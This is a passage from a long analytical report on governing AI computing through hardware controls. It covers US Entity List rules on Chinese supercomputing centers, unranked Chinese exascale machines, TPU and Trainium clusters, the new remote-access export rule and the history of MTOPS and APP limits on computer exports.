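### Was the Shenzhen center on the Entity List?

It was, from April 2021. By then the US government had gone a good deal further than it had in 2015.

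The first extension came in June 2019, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) named NUDT, the computer maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology as the three organisations leading China's exascale work. NUDT was already listed, so the rule added Sugon, the Wuxi institute (which it traces to a research institute of the Chinese military's General Staff) and three chip companies linked to Sugon, one of which designs x86 processors, the type Intel and AMD make. It also replaced case-by-case review with a presumption of denial for the new names.

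According to the same rule, NUDT kept buying after 2015 under another name, Hunan Guofang Keji University, at four addresses that were not on the list. An exporter who checked the customer's name and address would have found no match. The bureau did not add the alias and the addresses until 2019.

In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) brought in seven more, again with a presumption of denial:

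- the national supercomputing centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou;
- the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center and Sunway Microelectronics, two organisations behind Sunway chips;
- Tianjin Phytium Information Technology, another chip designer.

The Shenzhen center's listed aliases include Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, and a company with almost the same name appears in Dongarra's report as a co-builder of LineShine. Yutong Lu, the machine's chief designer, directs the centers in both Guangzhou and Shenzhen, according to a biography in the brain-simulation paper by Feng and colleagues. LineShine thus came from the Shenzhen center, which had been on the Entity List for two years when hardware development began, while Lu's Guangzhou center had been on it for eight.

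The officials who made these rules were thinking about weapons. In a statement from the US Department of Commerce (2021), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles as examples of what supercomputers are for, and AI is not among the stated grounds for the seven listings. Still, the listings very probably influenced how people in Shenzhen built their next machine. A center that faces a presumption of denial on every American product has a strong reason to avoid Nvidia GPUs, whatever it wants the computer for.

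The policy did not prevent China from building a world-leading machine, LineShine, but how much it slowed China down is harder to judge. A Shenzhen center with free access to American parts might have had a better machine sooner, and no public evidence settles the question.

### Two machines that never entered the TOP500

While these lists grew, China stopped publicizing its largest computers, plausibly because publicity could lead to restrictions. The 2015 rule cited two machines by name, and the 2019 rule named the institutions leading the exascale effort. China's first two exascale-class systems never appeared on the TOP500, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from scientists who used them.

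Han, Zhang and colleagues describe both machines in *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026). They ran the same program on four Chinese supercomputers to simulate how the steel in a nuclear reactor's pressure vessel becomes brittle over decades. According to their paper, the new Sunway has 107,520 nodes, each with one SW26010 Pro processor, and Tianhe-3 has more than 110,000 nodes, each built around an MT-3000 processor. The table compares these figures with those of the two machines that did enter the list. The 16-bit rates come from a combustion study, *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025), and the new Sunway's rate is scaled to 107,520 nodes.

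| Machine | Processor | Nodes | 64-bit peak (petaflop/s) | 16-bit peak (petaflop/s) | HPL score (petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaihuLight | SW26010 | 40,960 | 125 | – | 93 |
| New Sunway | SW26010 Pro | 107,520 | 1,500 | 5,900 | none submitted |
| Tianhe-3 | MT-3000 | over 110,000 | 1,600 | – | none submitted |
| Fugaku | A64FX | 158,976 | 537 | 2,100 | 415 (on 96% of nodes) |

If the new Sunway reached the same share of its peak on HPL as TaihuLight did, it would score about 1,100 petaflop/s. Researchers were already using the whole machine in 2021, when Fugaku led the TOP500 with well under half that score. Anyone who relied on the ranking that year was probably wrong about which country owned the world's fastest supercomputer.

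### How good is evidence from papers?

Public information about the new Sunway is pretty good. Papers about large computations have to describe the computer so that other specialists can judge the results, and several groups have published closely matching descriptions since 2021. In August 2021, *Bridging the Gap between Deep Learning and Frustrated Quantum Spin System* described the chip's six groups of cores. In October, *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* added details of the memory, 96 gigabytes per processor at 307 gigabytes a second, and reported a simulation on 107,520 processors with 41,932,800 cores. This works out to exactly 390 cores per processor, which matches the chip's layout.

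An outsider can check the claimed speed too. *TensorMD* (2023), a paper on molecular simulation, gives the compute cores a clock rate of 2.15 billion cycles a second and vector instructions 512 bits wide, enough to handle eight 64-bit numbers at once. If each core multiplies and adds eight pairs per cycle, the 384 compute cores perform 13.2 trillion operations a second. The combustion study gives 13.8 trillion, which is within 5 percent of that figure.

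Sources also disagree on other details. The combustion study gives the new Sunway 102,400 nodes, 5 percent fewer than Han and colleagues do. *TensorMD* calls the processor the SW39000, other papers call it the SW26010P or SW26010 Pro, and the press has used SW39010. *PWDFT-SW* (2024), a paper on simulating materials, says an earlier program ran on 399,360 nodes, nearly four times as many as the machine has. Each processor has 390 cores, and 399,360 is exactly 1,024 times 390, so the program almost certainly ran on 1,024 processors and someone wrote "nodes" for "cores". Taken literally, the sentence overstates the size of the run by a factor of 390.

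The evidence for Tianhe-3 is thinner. Han and colleagues used at most 8,192 of its nodes, so their paper demonstrates the performance of less than a tenth of the machine. Their figures also don't quite agree. At 11.5 trillion operations a second per processor, 110,000 nodes would have a peak of 1.27 exaflop/s, and reaching the stated 1.6 would take about 139,000. The actual node count may be much higher than the paper's "more than 110,000", or the peaks given for the processor and the whole machine may refer to different clock speeds. An estimate of Tianhe-3's capacity should carry an error of at least a quarter.

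Another source is the April 2022 programme of PPoPP, a conference on parallel programming, which lists a run on 103,912 processors with over 40 million cores, evidently on the new Sunway. The run followed the rules of Graph 500, a benchmark that searches through large networks of connected points. The secrecy was never complete, since the builders were apparently willing to let researchers publish benchmark results from the machine even though it was unranked.

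Papers can even give early warning of a new machine. The combustion study, published in August 2025, describes tests on an "LS pilot system" of 256 nodes, each with two of the LX2 processors that LineShine uses. It described the chip ten months before LineShine took first place, and well before the preprints of spring 2026 revealed the machine's full size.

This method finds only computers whose owners allow open science on them. A weapons laboratory or a company training a commercial model has no need to publish anything about its hardware, so a lack of papers doesn't show that no machine exists. Even scientists in China may not know about every machine there. Han and colleagues call ORISE, with a peak of 200 petaflop/s, the most advanced GPU-based supercomputer in the country. The same spring, Zhou and colleagues described training runs on CNIS, a Chinese accelerator machine with more than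 seven times that peak. Perhaps CNIS's accelerators don't count as GPUs, or perhaps Han's group hadn't heard of CNIS.

Both machines show a problem with governing AI through hardware, which is that outsiders may not know a machine exists. No change to the definition of an AI chip would have put either one on a register. They became known because researchers wanted to publish physics results.

### Is the MT-3000 a CPU?

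Han and colleagues class Tianhe-3 as a CPU-based supercomputer, but they count three kinds of core in its processor: 16 general-purpose cores, 96 control cores and 1,536 that they call accelerator cores. The general-purpose cores have their own area of the chip, and the others are in four acceleration zones. Each zone has its own 48 megabytes of fast memory and 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

The MT-3000 appears to split work the way a CPU and a separate GPU do, but on a single chip. It needs no other processor to run it, so it is a CPU if an accelerator is defined as something a builder attaches to a CPU, but it is mostly an accelerator if chips are classified by which circuits do the heavy arithmetic.

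Other chips make the usual labels look fairly arbitrary. El Capitan's AMD chips also combine CPU and GPU cores, yet it is usually counted as a machine with accelerators. The SW26010 has a few management cores and many simple compute cores, though each management core shares a memory controller with its compute cores. Fugaku's A64FX is a CPU by any definition, with 48 similar cores that can all run ordinary programs. So is LineShine's LX2, even though each of its cores contains a matrix engine.

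If a regulator asked the owners of these machines to declare their accelerators, NUDT could truthfully report none, while the Livermore laboratory, which runs El Capitan, could report a long list. A builder can exploit this gap in the definition without hiding anything or changing the design. The gap also makes "supercomputers without GPUs" a looser category than it sounds. Of the machines here, only Fugaku and LineShine do their arithmetic on general-purpose cores.

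### BaGuaLu, a very large model with no known result

Two projects show what these earlier machines could do for AI. The more spectacular is BaGuaLu, a system for training language models on the new Sunway. Its developers presented it at PPoPP in 2022 in a paper whose title refers to "brain scale" models on over 37 million cores. Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* reports that the run used 96,000 nodes, which at 390 cores each makes 37.4 million cores.

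The BaGuaLu paper reports a rate of over 1 exaflop/s in mixed precision for a model with 14.5 trillion parameters. It also says the system could train a model with 174 trillion parameters, which the developers compared with the number of synapses in a human brain. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese scientists had trained a 174-trillion-parameter model, but the paper gives only speeds for a model of that size. A system can run and time a few training steps without producing a useful model, and no evidence suggests that BaGuaLu's largest model got further than that.

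The parameter counts are less impressive than they look because they reflect the size of the machine's memory more than the amount of training. BaGuaLu trains mixture-of-experts models, in which each piece of text passes through only a small part of the network. Developers can add experts, and with them parameters, while the arithmetic per word stays nearly the same. Memory limits how many they can add. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, including the optimizer's records, so 174 trillion parameters need about 2.8 petabytes. The 96,000 nodes have 9.2 petabytes between them.

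The most meaningful figure is the sustained rate of one exaflop/s. It is about 19 percent of the 16-bit peak of those 96,000 nodes, slightly better than the 16 percent that Zhang and colleagues got from LineShine on a different kind of model. The rate is also about two-thirds of what LineShine sustained in that test four years later. At one exaflop/s, a machine reaches the legal threshold of 10^25 operations in about 116 days. In theory, China has had a machine without separate accelerators that could do this since about the time ChatGPT was first released, and it was not on the TOP500.

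That probably didn't happen. Nobody has shown that the new Sunway can keep a training run going for months. Its memory is also slow relative to its arithmetic. In the time a processor takes to fetch one 64-bit number from memory, it could perform about 360 operations, compared with about 120 on LineShine's LX2. This matters little for large matrix multiplications, which reuse each number many times, but it slows other parts of training. The whole machine's peak 16-bit performance matches that of about 6,000 H100s, which was a large cluster in 2022 but is a small one now.

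### Fugaku-LLM, a small model that works

In May 2024 a Japanese team from universities, companies and RIKEN, the research institute that runs Fugaku, released a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on Fugaku's CPUs. According to Tokyo Tech's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024), GPUs were scarce worldwide, and the team wanted to show that it could train a language model on Japanese CPUs.

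The researchers trained the model from scratch on 380 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. About 60 percent of the text was Japanese. They adapted Megatron-DeepSpeed, a standard framework for training on GPU clusters, and rewrote the matrix multiplication and communication code, which made multiplication six times as fast and communication three times as fast. The finished model averaged 5.5 on a Japanese version of MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning. Tokyo Tech called this the best result for an open model trained on original data in Japan, a category that excludes models Japanese companies had built by further training foreign ones. Anyone can download and use Fugaku-LLM.

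At about six operations per parameter for each token, the training compute of Fugaku-LLM was:

6 × (13 × 10^9) × (380 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^22 operations.

That is about 1/340 of the 10^25 threshold. At BaGuaLu's reported speed, the new Sunway would have finished the job in a little over eight hours.

Training took far longer on Fugaku. The Fugaku-LLM team used 13,824 nodes with a combined 16-bit peak of about 0.18 exaflop/s. Training would have taken less than two days at that peak, but around three months at the 2 percent of peak that Zhang and colleagues list for another run on Fujitsu's processors.

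The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024) pointed out that 13,824 nodes are only 8.7 percent of Fugaku, and suggested that the whole machine could train a model of perhaps 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens. This estimate is too generous because it multiplies both the parameters and the tokens by 11.5, the increase in the number of nodes. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so it rises about 130-fold. Even if the software scaled perfectly, the larger model would take 11.5 times as long to train as Fugaku-LLM, or about three years if Fugaku-LLM took three months.

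### Fugaku's successor will have GPUs

Tokyo Tech expected the lessons of Fugaku-LLM to help in designing Fugaku's successor. In August 2025 RIKEN announced that this machine, FugakuNEXT, would combine Fujitsu CPUs with Nvidia GPUs.

RIKEN had better reasons than most organisations to stay with CPUs. It had a domestic supplier, a machine that still does very well on sparse problems, and colleagues who knew from experience how to train a language model without GPUs. But Fugaku needed far more power for AI work than GPUs would have. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, the year Fugaku first led the TOP500, and about 6,700 of those GPUs would match Fugaku's peak 16-bit performance. At 400 watts each, they would draw 2.7 megawatts, compared with the 28 megawatts Dongarra gives for Fugaku. Servers, networking and cooling would add to the GPU figure, but not nearly enough to close the gap. GPUs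 also usually turn more of their peak performance into useful training.

The comparison is a bit unfair to newer CPUs, because Fugaku's designers built the A64FX for simulation and gave it no matrix engine. LineShine's processor has one and is at a smaller disadvantage to GPUs, but RIKEN could avoid that disadvantage entirely by buying GPUs. The Shenzhen center could not, because export licenses for it face a presumption of denial, so LineShine is poor evidence that anyone with access to GPUs will give them up.

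## Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium clusters

AI computing without GPUs can run on other accelerators, not just CPUs. The biggest examples are in the data centers of Google and Amazon, which train and run AI models on chips of their own design, the TPU (Tensor Processing Unit) and Trainium. Epoch AI estimates that, because of its TPUs, Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025.

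### How a systolic array works

A TPU does most of its computation in a systolic array, a grid of simple arithmetic cells that pass numbers to their neighbours in step with the chip's clock. The array is called systolic because this rhythm resembles a heartbeat.

Suppose one layer of a neural network has 128 inputs and 128 outputs, and the grid has 128 rows and 128 columns. The chip first loads one weight into each cell; the cell in row *k* and column *j* gets the weight linking input *k* to output *j*. The inputs then enter from the left, one to each row. On every clock cycle, a cell multiplies the input from its left by its weight, adds the product to a running sum from above, and passes the input right and the new sum down. The sum at the bottom of column *j* includes all 128 products and is output *j*. The next example follows one cycle behind, so when the grid is full, all 16,384 cells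 work at once.

This arrangement greatly reduces memory traffic, which saves energy because fetching a number from memory takes far more energy than multiplying it. Each input leaves memory once and takes part in 128 multiplications as it crosses the grid, and the partial sums never go back to storage. A tutorial from Google lists grids of 128 by 128 cells in TPUs released from 2017 to 2023, and 256 by 256 in the 2024 generation, where each input takes part in twice as many multiplications.

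A large grid is also inflexible. Sending *b* examples through an *n*-by-*n* grid takes *b* + 2*n* − 2 cycles, because the numbers need time to cross it. In a 128-by-128 grid, the cells are busy 94 percent of the time with 4,096 examples but only 6 percent of the time with 16, unless the next multiplication starts before the previous one finishes. A layer with 130 inputs also fits poorly, because the last two inputs need a second pass through a nearly empty grid. AI developers can choose sizes that fit, but developers of many scientific programs can't.

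A GPU splits its matrix hardware into smaller pieces. Nvidia's H100 has 528 matrix engines, each of which performs 512 multiplications per cycle in 16-bit formats, and thousands of threads feed them from nearby storage. This design uses more energy to move data, but programmers can give the threads almost any parallel task. The engines in LineShine's LX2 processor are even smaller, at 256 multiplications per cycle, and they keep the running sums in place while rows of inputs arrive. One 128-by-128 array therefore performs as many multiplications per cycle as 64 LX2 cores. But an LX2 core can run an operating system, whereas a TPU needs a separate CPU to direct it.

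### The size of the clusters

Google's newest training chip is the TPU 8t. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, describes a "superpod" of 9,600 chips that share two petabytes of high-bandwidth memory and perform 121 exaflop/s. Vahdat doesn't give the precision of that figure, but StorageReview identifies it as FP4, the 4-bit format. ServeTheHome (2026), reporting on a Google talk about the chip, noted that real training runs more slowly because some of the work needs numbers with more bits.

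A single TPU 8t reaches 12.6 petaflop/s in FP4, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. If it is half as fast in 8-bit formats, as is usual, it equals about 3.2 H100s, and a superpod equals about 30,000. LineShine equals 22,000 H100s by an 8-bit measure. Google's network can connect more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one data center, equivalent to about 430,000 H100s. Vahdat puts the limit for a single logical cluster at a million chips.

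AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) lists Trainium3's peak FP8 performance as 2.52 petaflop/s, or about 1.3 H100s. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells the chip in units of up to 144, called UltraServers, which reach 362 petaflop/s. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPU is nearly twice as fast per chip, but Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator, competing directly against Blackwell Ultra* puts the UltraServer slightly ahead of Nvidia's 72-GPU rack in FP8. Counting accelerators without adjusting for their performance would make the Amazon system appear twice as large as its Nvidia equivalent.

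Amazon says its clusters can grow to hundreds of thousands of Trainium3 chips, and Converge Digest gives a maximum of one million. Like Google's million, that is a design limit, not a count of running chips. Project Rainier, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, is better evidence of what has been installed. In October 2025 Amazon said Rainier was running nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, the previous generation. If each is half as fast as a Trainium3, together they would match about 300,000 H100s.

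Some of the best-known AI models depend on these chips. Vahdat writes that TPUs have powered Google's Gemini models for years, and Anthropic has said it uses TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs for Claude. Amazon trained its Nova Pro model on both Trainium and Nvidia hardware, according to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*. A full list is impossible because developers rarely say what they used. Hugging Face notes that Epoch AI's database of notable models lists the training hardware for only 38 percent of the closed ones.

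The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that world AI computing capacity had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. Nvidia's chips make up roughly 60 percent of that, which leaves about 6 million H100-equivalents from other designers, mostly Google and Amazon. AMD, whose chips are also GPUs, accounts for a small part of the remainder.

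These shares are rough. Epoch AI estimates sales because the companies rarely disclose them, and it leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Its conversion also uses only peak 8-bit speed, so two chips with the same rating can differ considerably in memory and software.

### Why the TOP500 doesn't include them

The ranking depends on a benchmark in 64-bit arithmetic, and these chips have little hardware for it. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles. FP64 has 53 significant binary digits and BF16 has eight, so one FP64 multiplier takes up about as much space as 44 BF16 multipliers. A company designing a chip only for neural networks therefore has good reason to leave out FP64 multipliers. Software can emulate 64-bit arithmetic on a TPU, but the resulting score would be a poor measure of what the cluster does well.

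Google and Amazon would also gain little from entering the Top500. A benchmark run takes a cluster away from paying customers or from the company's own models, and buyers of AI computing want to know how fast and cheaply the cluster trains models. A national laboratory benefits more from a high ranking because it has to justify public spending. Microsoft did enter Eagle, a cloud system with Nvidia GPUs that handle FP64 well, so cloud companies can take part when their hardware suits the test.

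### A GPU count and a performance score

A register of GPUs would leave out most of the computing capacity of the company that has the most. This is the same gap in definition that LineShine exposes, but hundreds of times larger. It is easy to close by replacing "GPU" with "AI accelerator", which covers the TPU and Trainium, though not the LX2.

A performance score can be applied to a chip whatever it is called. US export rules use Total Processing Performance (TPP), a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The last column below shows how many chips it takes to exceed 12 million TPP, the limit in a new US rule on rented computing.

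| Chip | Peak rate (trillions per second) | Bits | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,517 | 8 | 20,136 | 596 |
| Google TPU 8t | 12,600 | 4 | 50,400 | 239 |

All three are far above 4,800, the main licensing threshold for a single chip. Using the 4-bit rate doesn't inflate the TPU's score, since a chip that runs half as fast in 8 bits as in 4 gets the same TPP at both. But the score has no effect under an export rule if the chip never leaves the country, and it had little effect on people who used exported chips remotely.

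### Renting what you can't buy

US export law applies to shipments. The 2018 statute behind it covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, as Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains. A company in Shanghai that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet receives no chip, so the rules generally didn't stop it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security that supplying computing capacity fell outside the regulations because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

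Companies built businesses around this gap. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, partly to serve customers in China. The gap matters even more for TPUs and Trainium than for GPUs, because Google and Amazon have mostly kept their chips and rented out time on them. Epoch AI (2026) attributes all these chips to the two companies, but notes that Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

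American officials may know exactly where a data center is and which chips it holds, but still lack the legal reach to regulate it because there is no shipment to license.

### Where the US rules stand in late 2026

The US government has now tried to close the remote-access gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if they know that the center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials decide on licenses case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

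Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million TPP for one data center or several linked to work as one. The rule covers chips based on their export classification and performance, so TPUs and Trainium chips abroad count as well as the GPUs named in the title. A data center that already has the chips also needs a license before it starts renting that much capacity to a Chinese company. Existing providers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one.

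The limit seems sensible for training. At 40 percent utilization, 758 H100s would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, so a customer below the limit could adapt or run existing models but would struggle to train a frontier one. Customers might get around the limit by splitting the work among unrelated providers. This would work much better for running a finished model, where each site can handle requests independently, than for training, which needs fast links between the chips.

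Enforcement depends heavily on the data centers. Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers' ownership and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the license requirement also covers training a model for a restricted company, so an intermediary can't avoid it by handing over the finished model.

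It is less clear that the bureau has the power to do this. In a December 2025 statement, the sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act said the bureau had "no authority to require a license" for such access (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025). Their bill would give it that authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it by late November. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* lists the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defense bill, and this one isn't among them. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

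The bureau disagrees, saying its 2023 rule, which restricted exports "for an entity" based in China, already covered chips that a third-country data center rents to such an entity. This reading is hard to reconcile with the bureau's earlier advice, and a company facing penalties for past rentals would have a decent argument against them.

The new rule concerns exports to overseas data centers, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents TPUs in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could, because it defines remote access as a foreign user's access from a distance to an item under US jurisdiction, wherever the item is. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). These reports might help officials find such customers, but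 wouldn't create a license requirement.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

China's nearest counterpart to the TPU is Huawei's Ascend, an AI ASIC that Chinese companies use instead of or alongside Nvidia GPUs. Hugging Face lists ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a language model from the Chinese company Baidu, as trained on both Ascend chips and Nvidia GPUs. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, counts 213 research papers citing the Ascend 910 in 2026, up from 137 a year earlier. The increase is some evidence of wider use, but it is a poor measure of computing capacity.

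A GPU count would leave out Ascend clusters, as it does TPUs, but a performance score would include them. Neither measure gives the US government much control over a chip that Huawei supplies to a Chinese data center. Epoch AI assigns every Ascend chip to Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of significant sales abroad.

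## Export limits on whole computers

US officials rated whole computers long before they rated AI chips. In 1992 the Commerce Department defined a high-performance computer as one that scored 195 on its speed scale, and exporters needed a license for anything faster, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). Officials worried mainly about nuclear weapons, codebreaking and military command systems. The limit applied to the speed of the whole machine, so it would have covered a computer like LineShine whether or not its chips counted as accelerators.

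Limiting exports of whole computers suited an industry with few producers. The United States and Japan made most of the world's supercomputers in 1984, when they agreed to coordinate sales to other countries. These limits worked less well once buyers could build a fast computer from parts that had no export limits.

### How the government calculated a computer's speed

The scale was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter first calculated each processor's peak rate and multiplied it by 1/3 + *w*/96, where *w* is the length of the numbers in bits, so a 64-bit operation counted in full and a 16-bit one counted as half.

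The exporter then added up the processors, with a discount for the difficulty of making them work together. The text of the formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that later replaced it for computers. If the processors had separate memories and fast links, the first counted in full, numbers 2 to 32 at 75 percent, numbers 33 to 64 at 60 percent, numbers 65 to 256 at 45 percent, and the rest at 30 percent. A machine with 64 processors of 1,000 MTOPS each therefore scored:

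1,000 × (1 + 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.60) = 43,450 MTOPS.

Slow links reduced the score further. The exporter had to add processors together only if the hardware was specially designed to combine them, which left out ordinary computers that a buyer might connect later.

### Why the limit kept rising

The United States grouped countries into tiers in 1996. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in tier 3, for countries where officials saw some risk of weapons proliferation. The table shows how the limit changed, using the tier 3 limit from 1996 onward.

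| Year of decision | Limit without a license (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years as officials tried to keep it just above the scores of widely sold computers. In August 2000 they expected computers with eight processors and a score of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. The 2002 limit matched the score of a popular server with 32 Intel Itanium processors. By 2004 a new desktop computer scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the score that defined a high-performance computer in 1992.

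According to a 1998 report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the reasoning behind the 1996 increase was that attempts to control computers below 7,000 MTOPS would become increasingly ineffectual and would burden a vital industry. That is a fair argument about what a government can control, but those computers are still as useful to a weapons designer. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS.

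Two academic studies tried to find a better basis for the limit. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, concluded that the government could not effectively control exports of some computer systems. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, set out three conditions for a workable policy: some important security problems must need high-performance computers, some countries of concern must have the skills to work on them, and the computers must have features that make control possible. The study found many military uses but increasingly few that strongly met all three conditions. It judged hardware controls still viable, "although much weaker than in the past".

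### Clusters built from uncontrolled parts

The third condition was already failing by the late 1990s, because a laboratory could link many ordinary workstations or personal computers over a network and divide a large calculation among them. Each machine was within the limit, so its seller needed no license.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had used readily available components to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the 28,000 limit announced four months earlier. The report called the control system ineffective and quoted a Lawrence Livermore analysis that said ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". One Indian computing center on the US Entity List was advertising a cluster with commercially available network equipment.

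Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that people in China and India could build clusters, but that running one was harder than building it. A commercial supercomputer came with software to schedule hundreds of jobs and move their data, while the owner of a home-made cluster had to do much of that by hand. The extra work slowed buyers down, but it was a poor basis for a permanent control because software improves and anyone can copy it.

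GAO collected 12 possible changes to the system, several of which resemble current ideas for governing AI hardware. One was to count processors and require a license for computers with, for example, eight or more. This would have been simple, but government advisers pointed out that computer scientists didn't agree on what a processor was. Another was to use the Linpack benchmark, though industry representatives warned that designers would find ways around any benchmark. A third was to attach monitoring devices to exported computers. Officials doubted this would work because the buyer could tamper with the devices, and even a working device would not show what the computer was being used for.

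A Commerce Department committee had examined three replacements for MTOPS, none of which would have dealt with clusters. The government still raised the limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the next increase, to 85,000 MTOPS, was inadequately justified because the president's report acknowledged clustering but did not assess all the military uses of computers at the new level. In January 2001, President Clinton supported ending the controls, but a 1998 defense law required him to keep them.

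### Adjusted Peak Performance

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls on arms and civilian goods with military uses, agreed on a simpler measure. The United States adopted it in April 2006. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ

Here *R* is a processor's peak 64-bit rate in trillions of operations a second, and *W* is 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other processor. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). The first limit was 0.75 WT, which a computer with vector processors reached at 0.83 teraflop/s and any other computer reached at 2.5 teraflop/s.

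The weights reflected what officials wanted to control. Vector supercomputers, such as the Cray X1, were better at some weapons-related calculations than machines with ordinary processors. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the old formula obscured this difference and counted ordinary processors' short-number operations, which were meant for sound and video. That could overstate their scientific performance by up to a factor of two. The bureau called the 0.3 weight a rough approximation of relative performance over a representative range of programs.

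The new measure did not solve the clustering problem. Exporters must count processors together if they share memory or use specially designed hardware to work as one, but not if they communicate over a local network or through connections implemented in software. The bureau said the 0.75 WT limit took account of the commodity clusters that China already had on the TOP500. In effect, the government stopped trying to control clusters and kept control of specialized machines. Few exports were left to control. The bureau expected only six fewer license applications for fast computers over six months, a drop of about 90 percent.

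Governments have raised this limit too. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) includes one increase, and a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) raised the US limit to 70 WT. The limit had grown to 93 times its original figure in 17 years, doubling about every 2.6 years.

The pace is close to that of 64-bit computing on GPUs. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 64-bit (FP64) performance of Nvidia's data-center GPUs doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on the group of chips, while 16-bit (FP16) performance doubled every 1.43 years. A limit on 64-bit speed is therefore becoming a less reliable limit on a computer's capacity for AI.

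### A LineShine node and an AI server

If an American company wanted to export a computer identical to one LineShine node, the computer's score would depend on its peak of 120.6 teraflop/s in FP64 and on whether the LX2 is a vector processor. The 2006 rule defines a vector processor as one with at least two vector units and at least eight registers that each hold 64 or more 64-bit numbers.

The LX2 has vector instructions, but its registers are much too short to meet the definition. Each row that enters its matrix engine holds eight 64-bit numbers, and even the longest register Arm's vector extension allows holds only 32. The matrix engine's eight-by-eight grid holds 64 numbers, but the definition requires one-dimensional lists. The correct weight is therefore almost certainly 0.3, which gives the node a score of 36.2 WT, about half the limit. With a weight of 0.9, it would score 108.5 WT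 and need a license. With a weight of 0.3, two nodes connected by LineShine's special-purpose network would score 72.4 WT, just over the limit.

For comparison, the GPUs in a server with eight Nvidia B300s, introduced in 2025, together reach about 10 teraflop/s in FP64 and 18,000 in FP16, according to Nvidia's published figures. GPUs also take the 0.3 weight, because Nvidia's GPUs process numbers in groups of 32. The table includes an older server with eight H100s and leaves out the servers' CPUs, which would add a few WT.

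| Computer | FP64 (teraflop/s) | APP (WT) | FP16 (teraflop/s) | Over 70 WT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
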